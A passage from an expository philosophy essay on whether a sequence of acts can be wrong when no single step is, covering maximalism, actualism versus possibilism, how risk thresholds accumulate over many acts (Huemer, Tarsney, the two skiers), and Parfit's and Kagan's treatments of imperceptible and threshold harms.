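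Portmore agreed that the second medicine is wrong after the first, but he did not see how this affected his argument about the sequence. His answer is weak if Chappell's rule works, because we could then use a theory of single acts to judge sequences too. Portmore needs an example of a wrong sequence in which no act is wrong.

### Looking for a sequence with no wrong step

Permissible acts might make up an impermissible sequence when an agent does not know what she will do later. In *Supererogation and sequence*, Bales and Benn (2020) discuss Scrooge, who never breaks a specific obligation but always refuses to do anything more for others. Suppose he has an imperfect duty to give at some point. If he knows he will have exactly ten opportunities and refuses the first nine, it is wrong to refuse the tenth. If he does not know how many he will have, he can never be sure that a particular refusal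 breaks the duty. But each refusal makes it more likely that he will die without having given, and Bales and Benn suggest that at some point the risk is high enough that he must give the next time.

But suppose Scrooge dies unexpectedly after his third refusal. He has never given anything, yet no refusal was risky enough to be wrong. Whether this is a counterexample depends on whether we judge him by the facts or by the evidence he had. The third refusal was in fact his last chance to give, so by the first standard it was wrong. If we go by his evidence, no refusal was wrong, but then it is hard to blame him for the sequence either.

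The same distinction helps with an agent who could not have foreseen the combination. In one of Portmore's cases, a woman buys a car, and ten years later she decides to drive while sleepy and causes a fatal accident. Chappell replies that buying the car was not wrong given her evidence, because she had no reason to expect the accident. Similarly, a doctor might give both medicines when nobody could have known that they interact. The second injection and the whole sequence are then wrong judged by the facts, but neither is wrong judged by her evidence. We get a wrong sequence without a wrong step only if we judge the sequence by the facts and the steps by the evidence. People reviewing an accident can easily do this, since they know how the plan ended but ask whether each step was reasonable at the time. Limits on risk raise a separate problem, because every step can stay within a limit that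 the whole sequence exceeds.

Chappell's rule is harder to defend when several people share the steps. If two nurses each give one of the medicines, each injection kills the patient given the other, so both are wrong by the standard of the facts. But suppose there are three medicines, any two of which are lethal together, and three nurses inject one each at the same moment. The patient would still have died if any one of them had held back. If an act is wrong only when it makes the outcome worse, no nurse has acted wrongly, although together they have killed him. To keep his rule, Chappell would have to say that joining in is wrong even when it makes no difference.

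One could instead accept that such a set of acts is unfortunate but not wrong. Bales and Benn discuss the philosopher Brian Hedden's similar view of rationality, on which a person should treat her past and future selves as she treats other people. In the prisoners' dilemma, two people who each choose rationally end up worse off than if both had chosen irrationally, but Hedden does not conclude that their pair of choices is irrational. He treats one person's choices over time the same way. Bales and Benn reply that this is less convincing in ethics, because we often have a moral duty to coordinate with others.

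Steps that one person takes at the same moment are also hard to judge separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a case by Holly Goldman in which Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is going to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she is not going to accelerate. Since she is changing lanes, it seems she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Since she is not accelerating, it seems she should stay in her lane. But if she does both, she will hit the truck. The problem arises because each act is judged in circumstances that include her bad choice about the other. Chappell avoids this by comparing the most specific acts available at the time, such as staying in the lane without accelerating. So for simultaneous steps, he too judges the combination first.

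Bales and Benn tentatively believe that some sequences are wrong although no act in them is. In their example, any weekly amount of pocket money from nothing to £10 is acceptable, and Kwame gives one of his twin daughters £1 and the other £10. He could fix the inequality just as well by giving the first more as by giving the second less, so it seems arbitrary to call either payment wrong. They conclude that acts and sequences have separate norms. They admit that this view has an awkward consequence for Scrooge, who seems obliged to give on the tenth occasion after refusing on the first nine. They must say that his duty only forbids the sequence of ten refusals and doesn't require any particular act. This is hard to accept, because by then giving is the only way to avoid the forbidden sequence.

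Chappell can similarly say that Kwame acts wrongly when he gives the second twin £10, because once the first has her £1, this completes the unfair split. Had he paid them in the other order, giving the £1 would have been the wrong act. But in either order, the second payment is wrong because the amounts differ, which is a fact about the pair. Chappell could therefore be right that every wrong sequence has a wrong step, but mistaken in thinking that the verdict on the step comes before the verdict on the sequence.

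### Maximalism

Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends the opposite order of explanation. One option entails another if the agent cannot do the first without doing the second, as baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. A maximal option is, roughly, one that no other option entails. It is a complete course of action, specified as far as the agent can control it. According to maximalism,

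- a maximal option is permissible if and only if it has whatever feature makes acts right, such as having the best consequences;
- any other option is permissible if and only if some permissible option entails it.

If baking a pie is permissible, that is because it is part of some complete course of action that is permissible.

Portmore's main argument concerns cases in which a good whole has bad parts. Dr Singh can cure a patient by injecting drugs A and B at the same time, one with each hand. Either drug alone would kill him, and giving neither would leave him with a painful condition for life. She has a grudge against him and is going to give him only one, although she would give both if she responded properly to her reasons. Three plausible claims now conflict:

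- When no other moral consideration competes, an act is permissible exactly when no alternative would have better consequences.
- Whatever a permissible act entails is also permissible.
- Giving both drugs would have the best consequences, but giving A would not, because if she gave A she would not give B.

By the first and third claims, giving both drugs is permissible and giving A is not. But giving both entails giving A, so by the second claim giving A is permissible. Portmore resolves the contradiction by restricting the first claim to maximal options. On this view, Dr Singh may give A because she may give both, even though giving A would in fact be a disaster.

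In *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017), Campbell Brown shows that the problem can arise for any feature that all permissible acts are supposed to share, such as having the best consequences or, for a Kantian, following a rule that everyone could adopt. If an act is permissible, so is every act it implies, but the implied acts may lack the feature. Brown notes that people discussing maximalism had tended to assume that acts have some structure without examining it. He studies the relation of implication between acts and argues that attention to it gives maximalism a stronger defence.

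A simple model illustrates why this structure matters. Suppose every maximal option is a complete list of steps, and let P be the set of acceptable lists. Then

- a step is permissible if at least one list in P contains it;
- a step is obligatory if every list in P contains it.

For the doctor with two medicines that must not be combined, the acceptable lists in P are "only the first" and "only the second". Each medicine is on an acceptable list, but no acceptable list has both, so permissions do not agglomerate. Obligations do, because an obligatory step is on every acceptable list, so any two obligatory steps are on every acceptable list together. Boylan (2023) defends the agglomeration of obligations for moral uses of "ought", but not for uses that express expectation, as in "the train ought to be here by now".

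Chappell's rule also follows from the model. A step is wrong in context if, given the steps already taken, it leaves the agent no acceptable sequence to complete. A sequence in P contains no such step, because the sequence itself remains available until the end. A sequence outside P must contain one, because an acceptable sequence was available at the start and none is left at the end. So if one person takes the steps one after another, and we know which sequences are acceptable, both philosophers can give the same verdict on every sequence. They disagree about whether the verdict on the sequence explains the verdicts on its steps or the reverse. But a reviewer cannot use this test to find out what is in P, because she needs to know what is in P to judge the steps.

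Maximalism can seem a strange explanation of ordinary permissions, since brushing my teeth seems permissible simply because it prevents decay, whatever else I do. Portmore answers that if the only available brush had wire bristles, I would not be permitted to brush my teeth, because there would be no permissible way to do it. Another worry is that we can always describe an act more specifically, so no option is maximal. Portmore (2015), in *Morality, Rationality, and Performance Entailment*, replies that we can describe acts more precisely than we can control them. He can choose to hit a punching bag softly, but not with exactly 113.1052 newtons of force, so hitting it with exactly that force is not one of his options.

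### When the rest of the plan will not follow

The model above assumes that a step is acceptable as long as the agent could still complete an acceptable plan. But she may be able to complete it and fail to. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom a graduate student asks to review a paper before a job talk. In the encyclopedia's version there are three possible outcomes:

- if she agrees and reviews the paper, the student gets a first-rate job offer;
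- if she declines, the student finds someone else and gets a second-rate offer;
- if she agrees and does not review it, the student gets no offer.

Nothing would prevent her from reviewing the paper. But if she agreed, she would freely choose not to do it.

Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she can carry out over her life. Actualists say she ought to decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed. On the actualist view, she ought not to take the first step of the best plan.

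Actualists have handled this in different ways. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to agree and review the paper, but deny that she ought to agree. They therefore reject the principle that an obligation to do two things includes an obligation to do each. They see no conflict between the two verdicts because one concerns her options over the whole period and the other only what she can do now. Goldman's version starts with the acts available now and works forward from the best of them, so Procrastinate ought to decline and is never required to follow the better plan. Chappell does not face the conflict because he gives no verdicts on sequences. He holds that there is one thing to do at each moment, and for Procrastinate it is now to decline.

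The main argument against possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell her to decline. Possibilists reply that the best advice to give someone is not always a true statement of what they ought to do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists can add that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she would not write the review. This makes their view less reckless, but they thereby concede that the unconditional obligation is a poor guide for someone who knows how she will behave.

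Actualism seems to excuse people because of their own vices. Portmore describes Tony, who will beat his son later unless he lets off steam by slapping Valerie now, so it seems to follow that he ought to slap her. Chappell answers that if Tony can resolve now to control himself, he ought to do that, and that the slap is the right choice only if he can't, because then nothing he does now would lead to his hitting no one. Portmore agreed that if Tony makes no such resolution, not slapping Valerie would turn out worse than slapping her, but still thought he had better reason not to slap her.

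In his later papers Portmore argues that the description of Procrastinate leaves out a crucial fact, which is whether a firm resolution now would ensure that the review gets written. If it would, the professor should agree and make the resolution. If no resolution made now would have any effect, then agreeing and writing the review is not at present an option, and the professor should decline. Either way, maximalism gives a plausible verdict, because the part is judged by wholes that the agent can now bring about. Possibilists reject this account of options. They count agreeing and writing the review as an option because Procrastinate can agree now and will be able to write the review when the time comes.

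Others have looked for a position between the two camps. Timmerman describes a hybrid view with more than one "ought". In the practical sense of "ought", which takes a person's failings into account, it can be true that she ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. *Probabilism* offers a solution for those who think free choice requires an open future, so that there may be no settled fact about what Procrastinate would do.

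In practice, the two sides disagree about whether to approve a plan's first step on the strength of the rest of the plan. A manager who lets the assistant put the customer list in the report files, on the understanding that the assistant will remove it before opening the folder, is reasoning like a possibilist, whereas an actualist would ask whether the assistant will in fact remove it.

### Parts and wholes in law

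Courts face a version of the question when someone arranges to have a legal defence. Suppose a man provokes his rival into attacking him so that he can kill the rival in self-defence. Taken alone, the killing may meet the conditions for self-defence, but the whole course of conduct looks like murder. Christopher, in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, asks whether the status of the part should govern the status of the whole or the reverse. He examines three approaches:

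- Grant the defence but still hold the man liable, because the permissibility of the killing does not make the whole course permissible.
- Refuse the defence, because the impermissibility of the whole course makes the killing impermissible too.
- Support that refusal by analogy with deterrent threats, where the status of the whole also seems to govern the status of the part.

The first approach resembles Bales and Benn's separate norms for acts and sequences, and the second resembles maximalism. Chappell could look for the wrong in the provocation, because of what the man intended it to cause. Christopher challenges all three legal approaches.

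Deterrent threats are a case where a permissible course of action is supposed to justify one of its steps. Suppose a government threatens to retaliate if another country attacks, the attack comes anyway, and retaliating would now do only harm. According to the doctrine Christopher discusses, carrying out the threat may still be permissible because it belongs to a permissible course of action that began with making the threat. Maximalism does not settle this case by itself, because the verdict depends on when we judge the whole course of action. Before the attack, the policy may be the best one available, since the threat will probably work. After the attack, the government has already made the threat, and the best course still open to it may be not to retaliate.

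## Limits on the risk of each step and the risk of the whole plan

Under the careful principle of agglomeration, an agent may do two acts if each is permissible whether or not the agent does the other. This principle is harder to reconcile with limits on risk than with the case of the doctor's two medicines, because two risky acts can together exceed a limit even if neither affects the other.

### Three ways to treat a risk

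Absolutists believe that some kinds of act are wrong no matter how much good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. But courts are never certain that a defendant is guilty, so an absolutist has to say how much doubt is acceptable. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers:

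- No risk is acceptable. Courts could then never convict anyone. Other absolute rules would be just as demanding, since almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten.
- Enough good can justify any risk short of certainty. The prohibition would then almost never apply, because we are almost never certain that an act will break it.
- There is a threshold. Enough good can justify a risk below it, but nothing can justify a risk above it.

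The threshold seems the most sensible answer, but it conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which is the careful principle of agglomeration. He gives an example with numbers in a blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*. Suppose the limit is 5%, two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, and punishing them would do a lot of good. If the two chances are independent, we can reason as follows:

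1. The court may convict the first defendant, since 4% is below the limit. Convicting the second would not change the chance that the first is innocent, so this holds whether or not the court convicts the second.
2. For the same reason, it may convict the second whether or not it convicts the first.
3. By Huemer's principle, it may therefore convict both.
4. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is 7.84%. This is above the limit, so the court may not convict both.

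If n independent acts each have a risk p of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For twenty convictions, each with a 4% risk of being wrong, that chance is about 56%.

Thresholds cause the opposite problem for people who think a certain good is worth more than any amount of lesser goods. Suppose a donor thinks this about artistic masterpieces, and therefore supports an artist whenever the chance of a masterpiece is above some threshold. She has $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance is just below the threshold, so each grant on its own would be a mistake and the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so she should support both. This violates a second principle of Huemer's, "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right".

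As with the ibuprofen doses, knowing that each act is within the limit is not enough to judge the whole. For the doses, the exact numbers were enough, but here we also need to know how the risks are related. If both cases rest on one witness, who is either right about both defendants or wrong about both, the total risk is 4%. If at most one of the defendants can be innocent, it is 8%. For twenty convictions, the total could be anywhere from 4% to 80%.

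### Dividing one limit over the plan

One solution is to apply the limit to the whole sequence. Convicting the second defendant is then wrong if the court has already convicted the first, so the two acts are not permissible independently of each other. Huemer's principle therefore doesn't apply to them, and the solution is consistent with it.

A planner can apply this by dividing the limit among the steps. Suppose a company accepts at most a 5% risk that a twenty-step plan will leak its customer list. It can allow each step a risk of 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25%. The chance that at least one step causes a leak is never more than the sum of the steps' chances, because the sum counts every possible leak at least once. So the total risk is at most 5% even if the steps are not independent, and at most about 4.88% if they are. Statisticians use the same method, the Bonferroni correction, to limit the chance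 of a false positive when they run many tests.

| Number of acts | Total risk at 4% each, if independent | Each act's share of a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.84% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 55.8% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 0.05% |

Reviewers can then judge each step in isolation, as long as they know its share. If every step passes, the plan is within its limit. But some acceptable plans will fail this review. A plan with one step at 4% risk and nineteen with no risk is within the limit, yet the risky step far exceeds its share. The company could give that step a larger share, but only if somebody has looked at the whole plan.

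The method also assumes that any leak comes from a single step. In the office leak, no step carries any risk alone, so every step would pass.

Even where the method works, it can rule out long plans. Huemer imagines a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the limit, or 1 in 20,000 if the limit is 5%. A million convictions at just under that risk would still include about 50 innocent people on average, so the risk of punishing at least one is far above 5%. To keep the total within the limit, each conviction could carry a risk of at most 1 in 20 million, and hardly any evidence is that strong.

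The result also depends on what counts as one plan. If a jury has to count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof will rise with every trial until nobody can be convicted. If a jury counts only the risks it has taken itself, one that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence must be about 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury need only be 95% sure. Huemer points out that even members of the same jury might need different standards, depending on which juries they had served on before.

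A planner can get around a limit on a whole plan's risk by describing one plan as several. If the company treats its twenty steps as four plans of five steps, each with its own 5% limit, every step can carry a 1% risk. The total risk is then about 18% if the steps are independent.

Dividing up the possible outcomes of a single act can have the same effect. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses theories that ignore any possibility whose probability is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3%, and two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 civilians inside, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. On these theories, Boris must not fire,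 but Doris may, because both of her possible hits are below the threshold.

### The two skiers

The best-known argument against judging each act separately and ignoring the total risk comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers are going down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Under the moral theory you accept, you ought to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but must never kill someone who endangers them innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing.

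Suppose each of the two skiers has a chance p of being innocent, independently of the other. The chance that at least one is innocent is then 2p − p². With p = 4% and a limit of 5%, the theory not only permits but requires you to shoot each skier. Yet it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%.

If we judge each shot separately, you are permitted to shoot both skiers. But suppose you could kill them both with one bullet. That would be a single act with a risk of 7.84%, so it would be wrong. It is hard to believe that whether you are permitted to kill two people depends on how many bullets you use.

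### Separate limits for separate people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the prohibition exists to protect individuals. They consider the risk of wronging each person separately, because nobody has a claim against you on behalf of the two skiers combined. Each skier faces a 4% risk of being wronged, so on their view you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This view would also permit criminal justice, since a court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people but may impose only a small risk on any one of them.

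The conflict returns when several risks fall on the same person. If two acts each have an independent 4% chance of violating one man's rights, his total risk is 7.84%, and doing both is wrong even though each is permissible. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer. Still, a reviewer using this approach would have to track what every step does to each person, which she can't do by looking at steps in isolation.

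His main objection is that the rule ignores how many people are at risk. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways:

- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant;
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that none are;
- let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

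The three options would cause about 0.1, 50 and a million innocent deaths in expectation. But the rule forbids only the first, because it is the only one that exposes anyone to a risk above 10%.

Tenenbaum gives a similar example in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017). If you drive to the shop for running shoes, your car will release a virus that moves rapidly from person to person. The virus is almost certain to kill someone within an hour, but each person's risk is only about 1 in 7 billion. Driving is clearly wrong. Tenenbaum argues that if the virus kills someone, that particular person will have a complaint, and you could have foreseen that there would be such a victim.

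### Knowledge instead of probability

Tenenbaum proposes replacing the threshold with a knowledge requirement. You may kill someone in self-defence if and only if you know that he is a culpable aggressor. The rule contains no probabilities, so there are no risks to add up. If you know that each skier is a deliberate killer, you may shoot both.

But knowledge does not always carry over from the steps to the whole. A soldier might know, each time he fires, that his target is a culpable aggressor. Before a long war, however, he does not know that he will never make a mistake. So going to war seems wrong if he judges the war as a whole, but not if he judges it one shot at a time.

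Tenenbaum accepts that a series can be wrong even if every act in it is permissible. Suppose a woman sometimes takes her dog to work, where one colleague is severely allergic. The colleague would be in danger only if he were stuck in a lift with the dog, which is so unlikely that bringing it is acceptable. Then the woman becomes the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now creates a significant risk. The woman could have called it a tragic coincidence if her colleague had fallen ill after one of the occasional rides, but she no longer has that excuse as lift operator.

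If Tenenbaum is right, this is the kind of case Portmore needed against Chappell, a wrong sequence in which no step is wrong. Chappell could reply that accepting the job with the intention of bringing the dog is itself a wrong act. Tenenbaum agrees that adopting a policy is a separate act, but he thinks a good policy can allow occasional exceptions. That makes it hard to identify a particular ride as wrong.

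He does not think that combining acts always changes their moral character. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in six chambers, is as bad as firing one revolver with four bullets, since both carry a risk of about 67%. But setting up a justice system is a different kind of act from holding a trial, so different rules may apply to it. This avoids a ban on courts, but a reviewer would need some way to tell which plans are different in kind from their steps.

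### Tarsney's threshold

Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to choose 5% rather than 4% or 6%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose a dominated option.

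Suppose you have a ticket for a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. There are four possible outcomes, from worst to best:

- you go to the game and break a promise;
- you paint, although you never promised to (worth 5);
- you go to the game, having made no promise (worth 20);
- you keep your promise.

Let q be the chance that you promised. Painting gives you an outcome worth at least 20 with probability q, and the game does so with probability 1 − q. Painting is also certain to avoid the worst outcome, so it dominates exactly when q is at least 50%. If your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worse than painting, this threshold falls to 40%.

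These thresholds are far too lax for serious wrongs, because under them a judge could convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats them as a minimum that allows for stricter rules.

To deal with the skiers, Tarsney adds a principle he calls Minimalism, which sets no separate risk limit for a combination of choices. If the combination has a moral status at all, it follows from the verdicts on the separate choices. Since you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. This holds even if you kill both with one bullet, because you are still deciding separately about each skier. But if your only options were to shoot both or neither, you would face a single choice with the combined risk, and shooting would be wrong. Tarsney admits it is counterintuitive that whether you may kill both with one bullet depends on whether you could have shot them separately.

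He thinks absolutists cannot avoid some cost of this kind. Suppose you may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then it seems that:

1. a thousand people may each take such a risk;
2. one person may take a thousand of them over her lifetime;
3. she may take them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons;
4. she may use a master button that has the same effect;
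5. she may press the master button even if it is the only one;
6. she may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die;
7. she may press it even if she knows their names.

With a thousand independent risks, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 99.996%. By the last step of the argument, she is permitted to kill ten people for certain to save 10,000, a conclusion absolutists reject. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop the argument is the fifth step, where a thousand choices become one.

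Minimalism removes the conflict between judgments of the acts and judgments of the sequence by not checking the sequence independently. Someone who reviewed plans this way would approve a thousand separate steps that together were almost certain to kill an innocent person.

### Which theories can guide risky choices

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks which absolutist theories can handle risk at all. He first considers theories that forbid an act because of its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it to the alternatives. He proves that no such theory can meet all of these conditions:

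- it gives every act a consistent verdict;
- it permits some acts that might break an absolute rule;
- it forbids some acts that are not certain to break one;
- it gives the same verdict on the same conduct, whether we describe it as one plan or as many acts;
- what one moral feature contributes to an act's value does not depend on which other features are present.

The second and third conditions require some threshold. If we combine many permissible risks, each remains permissible by the last condition, so the plan made up of them is permissible by the fourth. But with enough steps, the plan exceeds the threshold and is impermissible, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't apply to Tenenbaum's view, because he denies that the moral properties of a plan always reduce to those of its steps.

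These theories also fail when every option is above the threshold. If the limit is 5% and you must choose between a 6% and a 60% risk of killing an innocent person, they forbid both and don't require you to choose the smaller risk.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a wrong counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of committing it counts with weight p × W. Suppose punishing an innocent person has a weight of 100 and each conviction does 10 units of good. A conviction with a 4% risk is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and twenty such convictions are worth 120. The expected number of wrongful convictions is the sum of the separate chances, even when these are not independent. So if the benefits also add up, verdicts on the steps never conflict with the verdict on the plan. But on this view, enough good can justify knowingly punishing an innocent person. Lee-Stronach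 proves that no theory can keep absolute constraints if it maximizes expected value and also lets each moral feature contribute independently.

He finds two approaches that keep absolute constraints and meet the first four conditions. The first minimizes expected wrongdoing and considers other benefits only to break ties. It is also compatible with the last condition. Expected wrongdoing adds up across steps, so the steps and the plan don't conflict. But the slightest extra risk of wrongdoing then outweighs any amount of good. Barrington quotes Kagan's description of people who would have to stay "huddled in the corner" for fear of killing someone.

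The second approach gives up the last condition and caps how much doing good can count against avoiding wrongs. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, also find capped values more promising than treating a life as infinitely more important than minor ailments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. You may then never do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but you may take up to a 10% risk of killing one if enough lives are at stake. Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that the value of doing good partly depends on not doing wrong, an idea he traces to Kant.

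In the skier case, suppose saving the first group is worth 50 and saving the second adds 25. Each shot has a 4% chance of killing an innocent person, and that risk counts as −40. Shooting one skier is worth 50 − 40 = 10, but shooting both is worth 75 − 80 = −5. So you may shoot either skier but not both. This is consistent with Huemer's principle, because each shot is permissible only if you don't take the other. But nobody can judge one shot without knowing about the other.

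The cap also brings back the problem of what counts as one plan. A large court system will almost certainly punish at least one innocent person, which counts as about −1,000 or worse, while all the good it does counts for at most 100. With these numbers, the system is forbidden. We could avoid this by giving each trial its own cap of 100, but then each skier would also get a separate cap, and we would again permit each shot while forbidding the single bullet that kills both.

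## Small harms and series of reasonable choices

Harms can accumulate just as risks can. If each act in a series hurts someone too little to notice, a reviewer who checks the acts one at a time may object to none of them, even if the series leaves the victim in agony. Super (2024), in *Collective Doings in Progress and the Attribution Problem*, calls this the inefficacy paradox. It arises when many people each do a little harm, and also when one person repeats the same small choice.

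### The harmless torturers

The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but the thousand turns together cause him severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

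Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as they used to. He lists five mistakes in "moral mathematics" that people make about the acts of large groups:

- crediting each member with an equal share of what the group achieves;
- considering only the effects of a single act, and not those of the set it belongs to;
- ignoring very small chances;
- ignoring very small effects on very many people;
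- ignoring effects that nobody can notice.

Dividing credit equally among people who act together can make one person's act look more important than it is. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each gets credit for five lives. It would then seem right for the fifth person to join the others instead of saving one other person who will die without her help.

Looking only at single acts has the opposite effect of hiding a wrong that people do together. Suppose two men shoot you at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed you. Neither act made the outcome worse, as with the three nurses who each inject one of three medicines. Parfit concluded in 1984 that each man acts wrongly because together they kill you.

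His example of a small chance is a vote in an American presidential election, which he estimates has a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is 200 million ÷ 100 million = 2 times the average benefit per person if that candidate wins. So the vote is worth casting if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

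The torturers' excuse depends on ignoring small or unnoticeable effects. Suppose each turn of a switch adds one unit of pain. Under either method each torturer causes 1,000 units, and together they cause a million. An auditor who records every unnoticeable increase as zero gets a total of zero for each torturer and for the whole group. She is right to add up the harms, but her total is wrong because she rounded each one to zero first.

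### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

Some people will object that one turn of the switch adds no pain at all, because pain that feels the same is the same. Parfit tests this idea on a case where the effects are good. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. A hundred people have already poured. Each further pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. We can then argue:

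1. Someone's pain cannot get better or worse unless he could notice the difference.
2. So the men's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on.
3. If one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third.
4. So their thirst is at least as bad with 1,000 pints as with 100.

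The conclusion is absurd. Parfit rejects the first premise because he thinks a man can mind his pain slightly less without being able to tell. Someone who keeps that premise must reject the third, and so must accept that acts which individually make nobody's pain worse can together make it much worse. She therefore cannot excuse the torturers either.

Parfit originally thought that we sometimes have to explain why an act is wrong by what a group does together. He changed his mind in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), which argues that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain this. On this view, if the two gunmen did not know about each other, each is to blame because he had reason to believe that his shot would kill.

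Parfit imagines that one of the torturers brings his nephew to work on a holiday and lets him press the button. A flash of lightning has already half-primed the machines, as half the torturers would have done by pressing their buttons on an ordinary day. The nephew belongs to no group of torturers, but he does exactly what each of them does on a working day. Parfit thinks that the nephew acts wrongly and that the lightning makes no difference. He also points out that we can't say who belongs to a harmful group without first finding out whose acts have some real effect.

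In these examples each act has the same effect however many other people act, so the harm is strictly additive, and a judge who knows the exact effect of one button can work out the effect of a thousand. But if the water cart is full, another pint will only make a pint overflow, so a judge assessing one pint also has to know how full the cart is. Parfit suggests correcting our intuitions about effects spread over many people by imagining the same total falling on one person.

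### One chicken in twenty-five

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan also wants to condemn each act for its own effects, but he doubts that the idea of unnoticeable pain makes sense. He begins with cases where most acts change nothing and a few trigger a large harm.

Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Your purchase makes a difference only if it brings the day's total to a multiple of 25, because he would otherwise have ordered one crate fewer. If you have no idea how many he will sell, the chance of this is 1 in 25. Say that one chicken's suffering on the farm counts as −10 and your dinner as +4. The expected value of buying a chicken is then

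(24/25) × 4 + (1/25) × (4 − 250) = 3.84 − 9.84 = −6.

This is what it would be if the butcher ordered one chicken for every one he sold, since 4 − 10 = −6.

The calculation has to use expected effects because the customers' actual effects don't add up to the total. If the day's sales are exactly 50, each customer could have spared 25 chickens by staying away. Those effects add up to 1,250 chickens, but the butcher orders only 50. If the sales are 67, no customer could have spared any chickens by staying away, yet he still orders 50.

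The result also depends on what the customer knows. Kagan accepts that if you knew there would be exactly 66 other sales, your purchase would do no harm. Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that the appeal to expected consequences fails more generally. Richard Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes how Julia Nefsky uses Budolfson's point about buffers in supply chains, which may let a customer be confident that sales are nowhere near a trigger. If your chance of triggering an order is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 25, the expected harm is only 0.25, and buying the chicken has an expected value of +3.75. Every customer could be in this position if sales are nearly always between 60 and 70. Each purchase would then pass the test, although together they lead to two crates of chickens a day.

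### Must some step make a difference?

Kagan argues that a torture machine must have a trigger, as his method requires, even though it seems not to have one. The machine has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain, and with all of them on, he says he is. If no switch changed how he felt, his answer would never change, and he would still deny being in pain at the end. So at least one switch makes him feel different.

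The difference between adjacent settings may be very hard to detect. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. An experimenter would need about 15,000 reports at each setting for an 80% chance of finding that difference with an ordinary statistical test. Or the victim might notice nothing when he compares settings 66 and 67 directly, but find that 66 feels like 0 and 67 does not. Kagan concludes that all such cases involve triggers, and that nobody can conclude that his own switch is harmless just because the victim does not react to it.

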